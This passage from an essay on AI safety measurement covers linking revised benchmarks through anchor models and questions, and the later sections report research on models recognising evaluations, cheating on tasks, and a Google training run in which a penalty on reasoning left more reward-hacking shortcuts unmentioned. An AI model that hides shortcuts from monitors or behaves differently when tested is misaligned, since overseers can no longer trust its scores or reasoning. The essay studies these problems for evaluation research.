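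National metrology institutes know how to run blind comparisons and calculate uncertainties, and some already have links to AI testing. The American institute, NIST, contains CAISI, and the British, Australian and EU teams used CAISI's version of a hacking benchmark in 2025. France's AI safety institute includes LNE, the national metrology laboratory. These links could combine expertise in metrology and AI testing, but neither country's role in the network includes maintaining an international reference for safety scores.

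MLCommons already comes closest to doing the job, at least for its own test. It could give its secret prompts and grader to a second organisation, which could then check the grades, but each additional holder makes a leak more likely.

The auditors are the least certain candidates. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitment follows from a voluntary accord signed in September, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. None of this requires the auditors to use the same safety test. If each chooses its own, nobody will be able to compare their findings without a shared reference from someone else.

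Copying the files to several institutes would cost little and would protect the reference if one of them closed or lost its funding. But an institute that only stores the files, or only labels responses that another institute has generated, cannot find faults in how other institutes run the model. Each institute would need enough computing power to run the whole test itself, and permission to publish a result that disagrees with the others.

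## Keeping one scale when a test is revised

An institute that kept a reference safety test couldn't use the same questions forever, because models would eventually pass nearly all of them. Suppose two models violate a policy on 0.02% and 0.2% of prompts. On a test of 1,000 prompts, they would average 0.2 and 2 violations, so one run would give little evidence that the second model's rate is ten times as high. Capability tests have the same problem. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, give the example of a Claude and a Qwen model that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but differed by over 20% on SuperGPQA, which is harder and covers more subjects.

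Questions also become less informative when they leak into training data. A model that has trained on a particular harmful prompt may refuse it but still comply when the same request is worded differently.

If a developer's old model violated the policy on 1% of last year's prompts and its new model does so on 3% of this year's harder ones, the new model may still be safer. To find out, someone has to estimate what the old model would have scored on the new test. *Linking* means estimating the function that converts scores on one version to the scale of the other. This requires *anchors*, which are models tested on both versions or questions that appear in both.

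### Models that took both versions

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has documented one revision of its test in detail. The test measures capability, but a safety test could use the same kind of link.

METR reports a *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the length of the tasks that a model completes at a given rate, usually 50%. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it, and the model's own working time doesn't count. METR has each model attempt the tasks several times and fits a curve of this form:

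$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here p is the model's probability of success and t is the human time. The probability is 50% where the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. If t is in minutes, α is 7 and β is 1, the horizon is 128 minutes. With the same values, the horizon for 80% success is 49 minutes.

A model with a two-hour horizon can have better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

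In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the total from 170 to 228, and changed the definition or the human time of 53 others. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. It also moved to different testing software. METR's announcement gives both estimates for seven models:

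| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as the later GPT-4's on the old version of the test and 59 times as long on the new one. Dividing the new figure for GPT-5 by the old figure for GPT-4 gives a ratio of 25, which is wrong on both scales. The estimated doubling time of the best models' horizons since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because METR had changed the test.

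METR checked how much of the change came from the software by running three models on the new tasks with both programs. The horizons were 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3, so most of the change came from the tasks and chance. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

### How straight is the link?

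Costa linked the two versions through seven models with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log_2(\text{new}) = a + b\,\log_2(\text{old})$$

If b is 1, every horizon changes by the same factor, and one correction works for all models. Costa estimated b at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that estimate, a doubling on the old scale corresponds to about a 2.31-fold increase on the new one (2 to the power 1.206). Across the interval, the increase ranges from 2.03-fold to 2.62-fold.

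The figures in METR's January table give a slightly higher slope, 1.26. METR corrected an error in its statistical method in March, which may explain the difference. The correction changed recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less (METR, 2026), so the scale can change even when the tasks and the models' answers don't.

The evidence for a slope above 1 comes almost entirely from the two versions of GPT-4. Without them, the January figures give a slope of 1.03, and the other five models' horizons rise by about 23% on average. Costa left out each model in turn and got slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, but at least one GPT-4 always remained in the calculation. The five-model slope is very uncertain, with an interval from about 0.6 to 1.5. The main weakness is that no model in the table has an old horizon between 8.5 and 56 minutes, so nobody can tell whether the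 line is straight in that range.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data using a flexible curve to relate how long a task takes people to how difficult it is for AI. They found the curve almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so tasks in this range that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both GPT-4 versions are in the flat range, where a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. The 57% fall in GPT-4's horizon could therefore be the result of a fairly small change in how often it succeeded.

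Seven models are also too few to detect a modest change of slope. Costa calculated that seven models give an 80% chance of detecting a departure from a slope of 1 only if the departure is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models if the scatter around the line and the spread of the models' scores stayed the same. By the same calculation, about ten models would be enough if their scores were twice as widely spread on the logarithmic scale and the link was still a straight line.

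Costa's method also treats the old scores as exact, although METR's original interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. To check whether this matters, one can choose the line that gives the converted old scores the same average and spread as the new ones, which treats the two versions alike. On the January figures, that line has a slope of 1.27, so the assumption makes little difference here. The two versions also share 155 tasks, some of them modified. A model that happened to do well on those tasks would score high on both versions, which makes the link look more precise than it would be for two separate sets of tasks.

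The result can also depend on how the scores are expressed. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 for percentages, 1.98 for their logarithms and 0.98 for *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. On the log-odds scale, going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%, because both double the odds. Log odds are a sensible choice for violation rates, since halving a rate from 2% to 1% is a large improvement that hardly shows on a percentage scale. But a slope near 1 does not prove that the two tests measure the same thing, because MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in its content and answer options.

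### When the old models are gone

If a laboratory still had every old model, it could run them all on the new test and wouldn't need a link. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others needed extensive changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. METR tested two models on the new tasks just before their developer withdrew them. Stored open-weight models avoid this problem.

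Both versions of the test must also be able to measure the common models well. By May 2026 METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable, because the test had too few tasks that long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model like this would be a poor anchor because its position on the old scale is so uncertain.

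In November, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none useful. Linking can account for longer tasks of the same kind. But designing a useful evaluation may require a different ability from writing software that passes an automatic check, and no formula can convert a score for one into a score for the other.

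### Questions that appear in both versions

Test developers can also keep some old questions in the new version. The usual mathematics comes from exam design, and the simplest form is the *Rasch model*, which gives the probability that a test-taker passes a question:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}))}$$

In a safety test, passing means giving a safe response, and "ability" is the AI model's tendency to do so. If ability equals difficulty, the probability of passing is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 88% if it is two units higher. The units are called logits because ability minus difficulty equals the log odds of passing.

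Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Testers therefore have to choose a zero for each calibration, and they often use the average ability of the AI models that took the test. If next year's group is weaker on average, the same questions will all look harder.

Suppose three anchor questions had difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale, and a new calibration gives these values:

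| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Second | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Third | 1 | 1.4 | +0.4 |

All three anchors are 0.4 higher on the new scale, so the zero has moved. To convert a result to the old scale, the tester subtracts 0.4. A model with an ability of 1.9 on the new scale has 1.5 on the old one. Its chance of passing the third anchor is 62% on either scale, because its ability exceeds the anchor's difficulty by 0.5 on both (1.9 − 1.4 and 1.5 − 1).

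Suppose the third anchor's new difficulty estimate is −0.3 instead of 1.4. The first two anchors still show a shift of +0.4, but the third shows −1.3. Models of average ability in the new group passed it 57% of the time, while the other anchors imply a pass rate of 20%.

Averaging the three shifts would be a mistake, because the one bad anchor would make every model on the new test look safer. The average is about −0.17, which would put the model at 2.07 on the old scale instead of 1.5. Its estimated violation rate on a question with a difficulty of zero would then be 11% instead of 18%.

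The tester should set the third anchor aside and find out what happened to it. The prompt may have leaked. To check, the tester could reword it without changing what it asks for, and see whether the pass rate drops back to around 20%. The tester could also compare models that finished training before the prompt became public with later ones. If both groups pass it more often than expected, the cause is more likely something else, such as a new grader or a different length limit.

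A leak is much harder to notice when it affects all the anchors. Suppose all three became easier by the same 1.7 logits. Their new estimates would be −2.3, −1.3 and −0.3, a shift of −1.3 for each. The anchors would agree perfectly, just as the prototype kilograms would have agreed if they had all lost the same mass. The tester would overestimate the new models' safety by 1.7 logits, so a true violation rate of 18% would look like 4%.

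Keeping the anchors secret makes this less likely. A laboratory can also test old open-weight models, stored before the leak, on freshly written questions. Since these models' abilities are already known, their answers can be used to place the fresh questions on the old difficulty scale. If a new model's ability is 3.2 on the anchors but only 1.5 on the fresh questions, it was probably trained on the anchors or on something very similar.

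### A fixed panel for refusal tests

Wang and colleagues built something close to this, called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. It uses a reference panel of nine open-weight models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. It has separate scales for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following instructions, and resisting pressure to agree with a user's false claims.

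Each panel model answered each question 40 times. Wang and colleagues kept a question only if at least one panel model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, since a question that every model always passes or always fails gives little information about where they are on the scale. This left 293 anchors for harmful requests and 299 for harmless ones. They set the panel's average ability to zero and estimated the questions' difficulties with the Rasch model. When a new model takes the test, the difficulties stay fixed and only its ability has to be estimated.

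To see how much the scale depended on the choice of panel, they removed one panel model at a time and recalculated the difficulties. The ranking of the questions hardly changed. On the harmful requests, the typical question's difficulty moved by 0.115 logits, but the removed model's ability moved by at most 0.034, because the questions' errors largely cancelled out. Still, the difficulties moved 2.5 to 3.6 times as far as they would have by chance if the Rasch model were exactly right, so a question's difficulty evidently depends to some extent on which models answer it.

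Wang and colleagues then tested five models from families that were not on the panel. A higher number in the last column means that the model answers more of the harmless requests:

| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| *Range of the panel* | *−0.76 to 1.05* | *−1.27 to 0.81* |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 3.60 | −2.20 |
| phi-4 | 2.19 | −0.25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1.78 | −1.18 |
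| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| granite-4.1-8b | 0.30 | −0.54 |

Falcon was by far the best at refusing harmful requests and the worst at answering harmless ones. At a difficulty of zero on each scale, it would refuse 97% of the harmful requests but also about 90% of the harmless ones. A test that measured only refusals of harmful requests would have ranked it as the safest model without showing that it refuses nearly everything that looks suspicious.

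Three of the five models were above the panel's range for harmful requests. A faster version of the test chooses a few suitable anchors for each model. Its estimates differed from those of the full set by an average of 0.74 logits for these three models and 0.13 for the other two. For Falcon, it gave 4.91 instead of 3.60.

For each model outside the range, Wang and colleagues added about 50 questions that the model passed about half the time. They had the panel answer these questions too, which put the questions on the existing scale. Falcon's estimate changed from 3.60 to 3.28, while the estimates for the two phi models changed by less than 0.1. The stated standard error for Falcon's new estimate is 0.03, but that assumes the questions' difficulties are exactly right, so the change of 0.32 is a better guide to the uncertainty.

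The scale is less reliable this far from the panel. Under the Rasch model, an average panel model passes a question with a difficulty of 3.3 about 3.6% of the time, or once or twice in 40 attempts. The question's position on the scale therefore depends on a few successes, and on the formula still being accurate in this range. To check the formula here, the panel would need some models with abilities around 3 or 4.

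### Tests that keep growing

If a test that adds questions every few months were fully recalibrated each time, every published score would change. In *Growing Pains* (2026), Habba and colleagues avoid this by keeping the anchors' values fixed. According to Wang and colleagues, new sets of questions and new models can then be added without recalibration. *Growing Pains* uses a version with several dimensions of ability, so a model can be strong in one and weak in another.

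Fixing the old values stops the published scale from moving, but errors can still build up. Suppose each revision uses only the previous version's questions as anchors, and each link has a random error of 0.1 logits. After nine revisions, the typical total error is 0.3 logits. If every link is wrong by 0.1 in the same direction, perhaps because a few anchors leak each year, the total is 0.9. Keeping some of the original secret questions in every version would let the laboratory check the latest version directly against the first.

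Models can also link sets of questions that don't overlap. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split tests that were too large to calibrate at once into blocks of at least 100 questions and calibrated each block separately. The same models had answered every question, and a model must have the same ability whichever block it is answering, so Li and colleagues could stretch and shift the blocks' scales until they matched. They had answers from more than 3,000 models, and few safety tests could use so many.

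The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. It estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models connect their tests. Nguyen and Fithian contrast it with METR's measure, which ties ability to human working time. The Epoch index has no such outside unit, so it can combine many kinds of test, but a gain of ten points has no obvious meaning outside the index.

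Some forecasters convert Epoch scores into METR time horizons, which adds a second link. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such conversions with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The conversion may still be accurate for METR's tasks, which are designed to be self-contained and to have a clear test of success, whereas real research is messier.

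### What linking requires

The old and new versions have to measure the same thing. This is hard to check if nobody has defined which tasks or prompts the test is supposed to represent. METR (2026) acknowledges in a January note that the range of tasks behind its test is not very well defined, and that different reasonable ways of extending it to longer tasks could give quite different trends. For example, all of METR's tasks can be done alone, but most human projects that take months require collaboration.

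An outside unit doesn't solve this by itself, because somebody has to measure it too. The forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under various assumptions about errors in the human times. But if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A scale can therefore be good enough for following a trend but poor for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed limit.

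Anchors also need to cover the whole range of scores. Costa's slope depended on two models because of the gap in scores between GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Wang's panel had no model that scored near Falcon.

The anchors also must not favour one family of models. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, searched five capability benchmarks for questions on which some families did better than others of equal overall ability. They compared the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They then rescored the models on only the half of the questions that differed least between families, keeping the same mix of topics and difficulty.

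The overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs of models from different families swapped places. But among pairs within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places on four of the five benchmarks. When random halves of the same questions were used, 11% to 25% of these pairs swapped, so the shorter test accounts for only part of the effect. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the chosen questions swapped no more pairs than random ones. No family gained consistently, so the result is not evidence that benchmarks favour a particular company. But a tester could change the order of two closely matched models by choosing different anchors.

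In a safety test, this could shift the scores of a whole model family. Suppose the anchors are 0.3 logits easier for one company's models than for others of equal ability. A model from that company with a true violation rate of 4% would appear to have a rate of 3%. The error is constant, so adding more anchors of the same kind would not remove it.

Zheng and Yang could look for such questions because they ranked between 204 and 673 models on each benchmark. Wang's panel of nine has three Qwen models, three Gemma, two Mistral and one from DeepSeek, which is too few to tell whether a question affects a whole family or only one model. The two phi models' high scores might mean that they are better at refusing harmful requests in general, or that these requests are easier for them.

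### Refusal scores

Refusal tests can meet these conditions within a limited range. The request, the policy and the grader can stay the same between versions, and archived models can answer both the old and new questions. Wang's results suggest that such a scale is fairly stable for models similar to the panel.

Ordinary requests and jailbreaks may not belong on one scale. A laboratory could test this by estimating each model's ability twice, once from each kind of prompt. If model A is 1 logit above model B on ordinary requests but 1 logit below it on jailbreaks, the two kinds of prompt do not measure a single ability and need separate scales. The same check would work for hazard categories, such as weapons and copyright.

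Covering the range is difficult because ordinary requests rarely produce violations. In the Rasch model, the information in one response is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of passing. This is 0.25 when P is 50% and 0.0099 when it is 99%. To measure ability equally well, a tester therefore needs about 25 times as many responses with prompts that the model passes 99% of the time as with harder prompts that it passes half the time. This is why Wang and colleagues chose questions with a pass probability near 50%.

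But a buyer may care more about ordinary requests, and a violation rate for those, estimated from hard prompts, depends heavily on the formula. For a model with an ability of 3.6 and an ordinary harmful request with a difficulty of −2, the Rasch model predicts a violation rate of 0.4%. If the true curve is 30% flatter, the rate is 1.9%, about five times as high. The two curves might be hard to tell apart near the 50% point, where most of the test data lie. A laboratory that wants to publish a rate for ordinary requests therefore has to measure it on ordinary requests, even though that takes many more responses.

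Differences between model families are also a problem, because developers disagree about what a model should refuse. If one company trains its models to refuse all requests for song lyrics and another allows short quotations, copyright questions will be easier for the first company's models than for equally cautious models from the second. Such questions may belong in the test, but they make poor anchors. A grader that misjudges one company's style of refusal can have the same effect, and replacing that grader between versions can change an anchor's difficulty for only some models.

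### Propensity scores

Propensities, such as how readily an agent exceeds its instructions, are harder to link. The Rasch model assumes that a higher level of the trait always makes a pass more likely, but for some behaviours the best level is in the middle. An agent that never asks for permission may delete files the user wanted, and one that asks before every step can't finish its work. If a pass means asking at the right moments, both will fail, and their scores won't show that one asks too little and the other too much. A tester could instead record whether the agent asked and use those records for the scale. People would then have to decide separately what level is best, which might differ between a hospital and a games company.

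Costa cites evidence that models' answers in repeated tests of behaviour change with the order of the questions, the persona, the conversation so far and whether the model reasons first. An anchor that came third in the old version and thirtieth in the new one may therefore differ in difficulty, even though its text is identical. For such tests, the common item has to be the whole conversation up to and including the question.

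Some of the most serious behaviour is also too rare to provide anchors. If an agent tampers with its monitoring in one run out of 10,000, testers may have no situation in which it does so half the time. They could build more tempting situations until it did, but they would then have to assume that the same tendency causes the tampering in both the original and the more tempting situations. For behaviour this rare, a laboratory would do better to report the number of incidents and runs separately for each version of the test.

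## When models or developers respond to the test

Reporting rare incidents separately for each test avoids a doubtful conversion, but it still relies on the assumption that the model would behave the same way outside the test. Clarke could safely assume that an iron bar expands by the same amount whether or not it lies under a microscope. A language model, however, may respond differently when the text it receives contains clues that somebody is testing it. Its developer can also train it until its test score improves. Either way, the violation rate could fall while the danger to users stays the same.

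This objection to the comparison with metrology is more basic than any problem with graders or software. If the effect repeats in every run, two laboratories that follow the protocol perfectly will get the same misleading rate.

### Telling a test from ordinary use

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It need not involve awareness in the everyday sense. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received 500 chat transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and judged which were which.

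They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript of the other kind. Guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Twenty-four of the 37 models did significantly better than chance. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. Current frontier models are far more capable than these, so their scores are probably higher.

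Much of this ability came from recognizing format. In a second experiment, test prompts and real-use prompts each came in two styles, benchmark and casual. The best score fell to 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491, slightly worse than guessing. Llama identified over 90% of the test prompts in benchmark style but mistook almost all the real-use prompts in that style for tests, so it was evidently treating the style as the sign of a test.

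A model's answers can also understate the information it has. Researchers look for this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. In experiments by Nayan and colleagues, probes stayed above 0.98 even after rewording pushed the models' answers below chance. But format can cause errors in probes too, and a signal inside a model does not necessarily affect what the model does.

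### Whether recognition changes behaviour

For 35 of the models, Nayan and colleagues added different framings to 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used safety test. One told the model that the situation was real, and another that a grader would assess its response. GPT-5.4-nano then judged whether each model had complied:

| Framing | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |
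| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

These averages do not support Nayan and colleagues' argument that test scores make models look safer than they will be in use. The models complied least when told that the situation was real, and ordinary benchmark prompts include no statement about whether it is real. But the models may not have treated what they were told as true, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether models are safer or less safe in use than in tests.

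The result also depended on the grader. With a simple keyword rule, all three averages fell between 17.3% and 17.9%. Of 140 combinations of model and framing, one showed a significant effect under the keyword rule, compared with 21 when GPT-5.4-nano was the grader.

Even the choice of what to count can determine whether a test shows an effect. In a separate test of one DeepSeek model on 2,587 pairs of prompts, calling a request hypothetical reduced outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. Compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. A laboratory that counts refusals would therefore report a fall in safety that one counting harmful answers would barely detect.

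Nayan and colleagues also compared their measures of awareness across models and found only one significant correlation out of 15. Models that were better at classifying transcripts tended to be less resistant to framing. This links recognition to behaviour, but a correlation between models cannot show that recognition caused the change.

Some reasoning models write that they are probably being tested. These statements are easy to count but are a poor measure of how much models respond to the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that such statements had little effect on behaviour. A model may also respond to a clue that it is being tested without mentioning the clue.

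What the model thinks the test is about seems to matter more. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI. The models worked as agents on long tasks and had to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

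Telling the models that they were in an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling them the test's correct objective changed their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one changed it substantially in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, an agent that treats a locked file as a test of its technical skill may try to open it, when in ordinary work it would have asked the user. Some of the gap may exist because the test situations were harder, since they were comparable to real use but not identical. The experiment in which models were told an objective is better evidence because the situations stayed the same.

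In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a small experiment on Anthropic's models, using a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

The added line may have worked because it revealed what the benchmark measured, so this result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's null result, though it appears to. The experiment took a couple of days and tested only this one change to the prompt, chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 still exploited a scoring flaw in an ordinary coding task.

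Together, these experiments are good evidence that many models can tell tests from ordinary use, and that clues about a test's purpose can change how models behave. They do not support applying one correction to all models, because even the direction of the error varies.

### How a penalty broke an indicator

Training can break the link between a score and its target even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google. Developers often reward a model for passing automatic checks, and models sometimes find shortcuts that pass the checks without doing the task properly. In this training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before answering. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of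 shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% is the fall in how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Meanwhile, the features of solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the totals would look like this, with the starting levels set to 100:

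| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Hacking-related terms | 100 | 39 |

The number of openly mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only about 10%, so most of the 61% drop came from the model using fewer of these terms. Someone monitoring the terms would have concluded that the model was taking 61% fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more.

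The indicator worked at first because the amount of discussion was roughly proportional to the number of shortcuts:

$$\text{terms} = k \times \text{shortcuts}$$

A penalty on the terms can reduce either factor on the right. The model could give up the shortcut and might then lose the reward for the task, or it could write less about the shortcut and keep the reward. Training makes whatever earns more reward more likely, so here it reduced k by 69%, from 1 to 39/126 in the table. Training a model against an indicator can change how the indicator relates to its target, whereas correcting a bar's length with its expansion coefficient leaves the coefficient unchanged.

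In a comparable run after Google had stopped applying the penalty to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, though it comes from only two runs. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. That keeps the reasoning more useful as an indicator, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will mention every shortcut. Even at the start of the run, the model left out about one in nine.

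### Training towards a score

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that training favours breaking a rule whenever that brings more reward on average, even after penalties. The argument covers agents that earn a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches a violation.

For example, suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks when it follows the rules and 80% when it breaks them. If success earns 10 points and a detected violation loses 20, following the rules earns 6 points on average. Breaking them earns 8 − 20d, where d is the chance of detection, so the agent scores higher by breaking the rules whenever d is below 10%. A better monitor can reverse this, but Baum warns that further training may also make the agent better at avoiding detection.

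If training raises the true violation rate from 10% to 12% while the share of violations that the monitor catches falls from 30% to 10%, the reported rate falls from 3% to 1.2%, assuming no false alarms. Baum's argument is about incentives and does not establish how often this happens. *why do models task game* provides some experimental support for one part of the argument, reporting that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to game a task depended on its beliefs about oversight and about the grader's ability.

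A developer can distort a score without training on the test. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all with a true violation rate of 4%, tests each on 500 prompts, and releases the one with the lowest measured rate. If the results are independent, the released version's measured rate will average about 2.5%, purely because the developer picked the luckiest version. Testing that version again on fresh prompts would bring the average back to 4%. This is another reason to keep a separate set of prompts for the published score.

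### Agreeing on the wrong quantity

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the concept its users care about. Keller and colleagues give the example of a claim about a model's mathematical reasoning that is based on its accuracy on maths problems. For a safety test, the concept might be the risk that a model helps someone cause harm, while the test records how many of 1,000 particular requests the model refuses.

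*Measuring What Matters*, by 42 researchers led from Oxford, reviewed 445 AI benchmarks. About half were meant to measure abstract ideas such as reasoning or harmlessness but did not clearly define them, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025). Only 16% of the reviewed studies used statistical methods to compare models, so some of the differences they reported may have been due to chance.

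The review also describes tests that measure something besides the intended ability. A model may solve a logic puzzle but lose the mark because it did not present the answer in a complicated format. In a safety test, the same fault could improve the model's score if the grader could not read a harmful, badly formatted answer and therefore passed it.

The reviewers recommend defining the concept precisely, choosing questions that represent real conditions, and analysing why models fail. Without a written definition, nobody can say which prompts a test is missing. A definition does not make a test valid, however, and a test without one may still measure something useful.

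Better agreement between laboratories would not solve this. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that will not give patients dangerous advice about medicines, and two laboratories test models A and B with requests for help with crimes. Both laboratories use the same prompts, settings and grader:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate at the first laboratory | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Violation rate at the second laboratory | 2.0% | 4.0% |
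| Dangerous answers to patients' questions | 3.0% | 1.0% |

The laboratories agree exactly and rank A as safer, but B is the better choice for the hospital. More runs would narrow the uncertainty of the first two rows but give no information about the third. The measurand was wrong for the hospital, although it would have been right for a company worried about criminal use.

### Making tests harder to game

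Keeping prompts secret, as AILuminate does, and replacing them regularly make it harder to train on the exact questions, but a model may still recognise the style of a test. A developer can also use public prompts from the same pool to prepare a model, which may improve its score on the secret prompts more than its safety on other kinds of request. Secrecy also makes construct validity harder to assess, because outsiders cannot read the prompts to judge whether they represent the intended risk. Keller and colleagues list how publishing a benchmark affects future testing as an open question.

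Testers can make a test harder to recognize by giving it the format of ordinary use. Detection dropped when Nayan and colleagues separated format from purpose, which suggests that this would work on many small models. Before using a test, a laboratory could mix its prompts with real requests and ask the model under test to tell them apart. An AUROC near 0.5 would be reassuring, but the model might still have the information internally, as probes showed for some models that answered poorly.

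Researchers can also try to stop test recognition from affecting a model's behaviour by adjusting the model's internal signals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted these signals so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew what behaviour to look for because they had trained the model to show it. Testers of a commercial model would need access to its internals, and they would not know in advance how it behaved with users.

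Sometimes a tester should not report a score. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Metrologists similarly reject a result whose uncertainty they cannot estimate.

Independent methods help if they have different weaknesses, as the Kibble balance and the silicon sphere do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which testers look for failures. But if a model recognises both the fixed tests and the simulations, their results may agree because they share an error. Monitoring real use is more independent, provided it does not use the same grader.

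### Checking against real use

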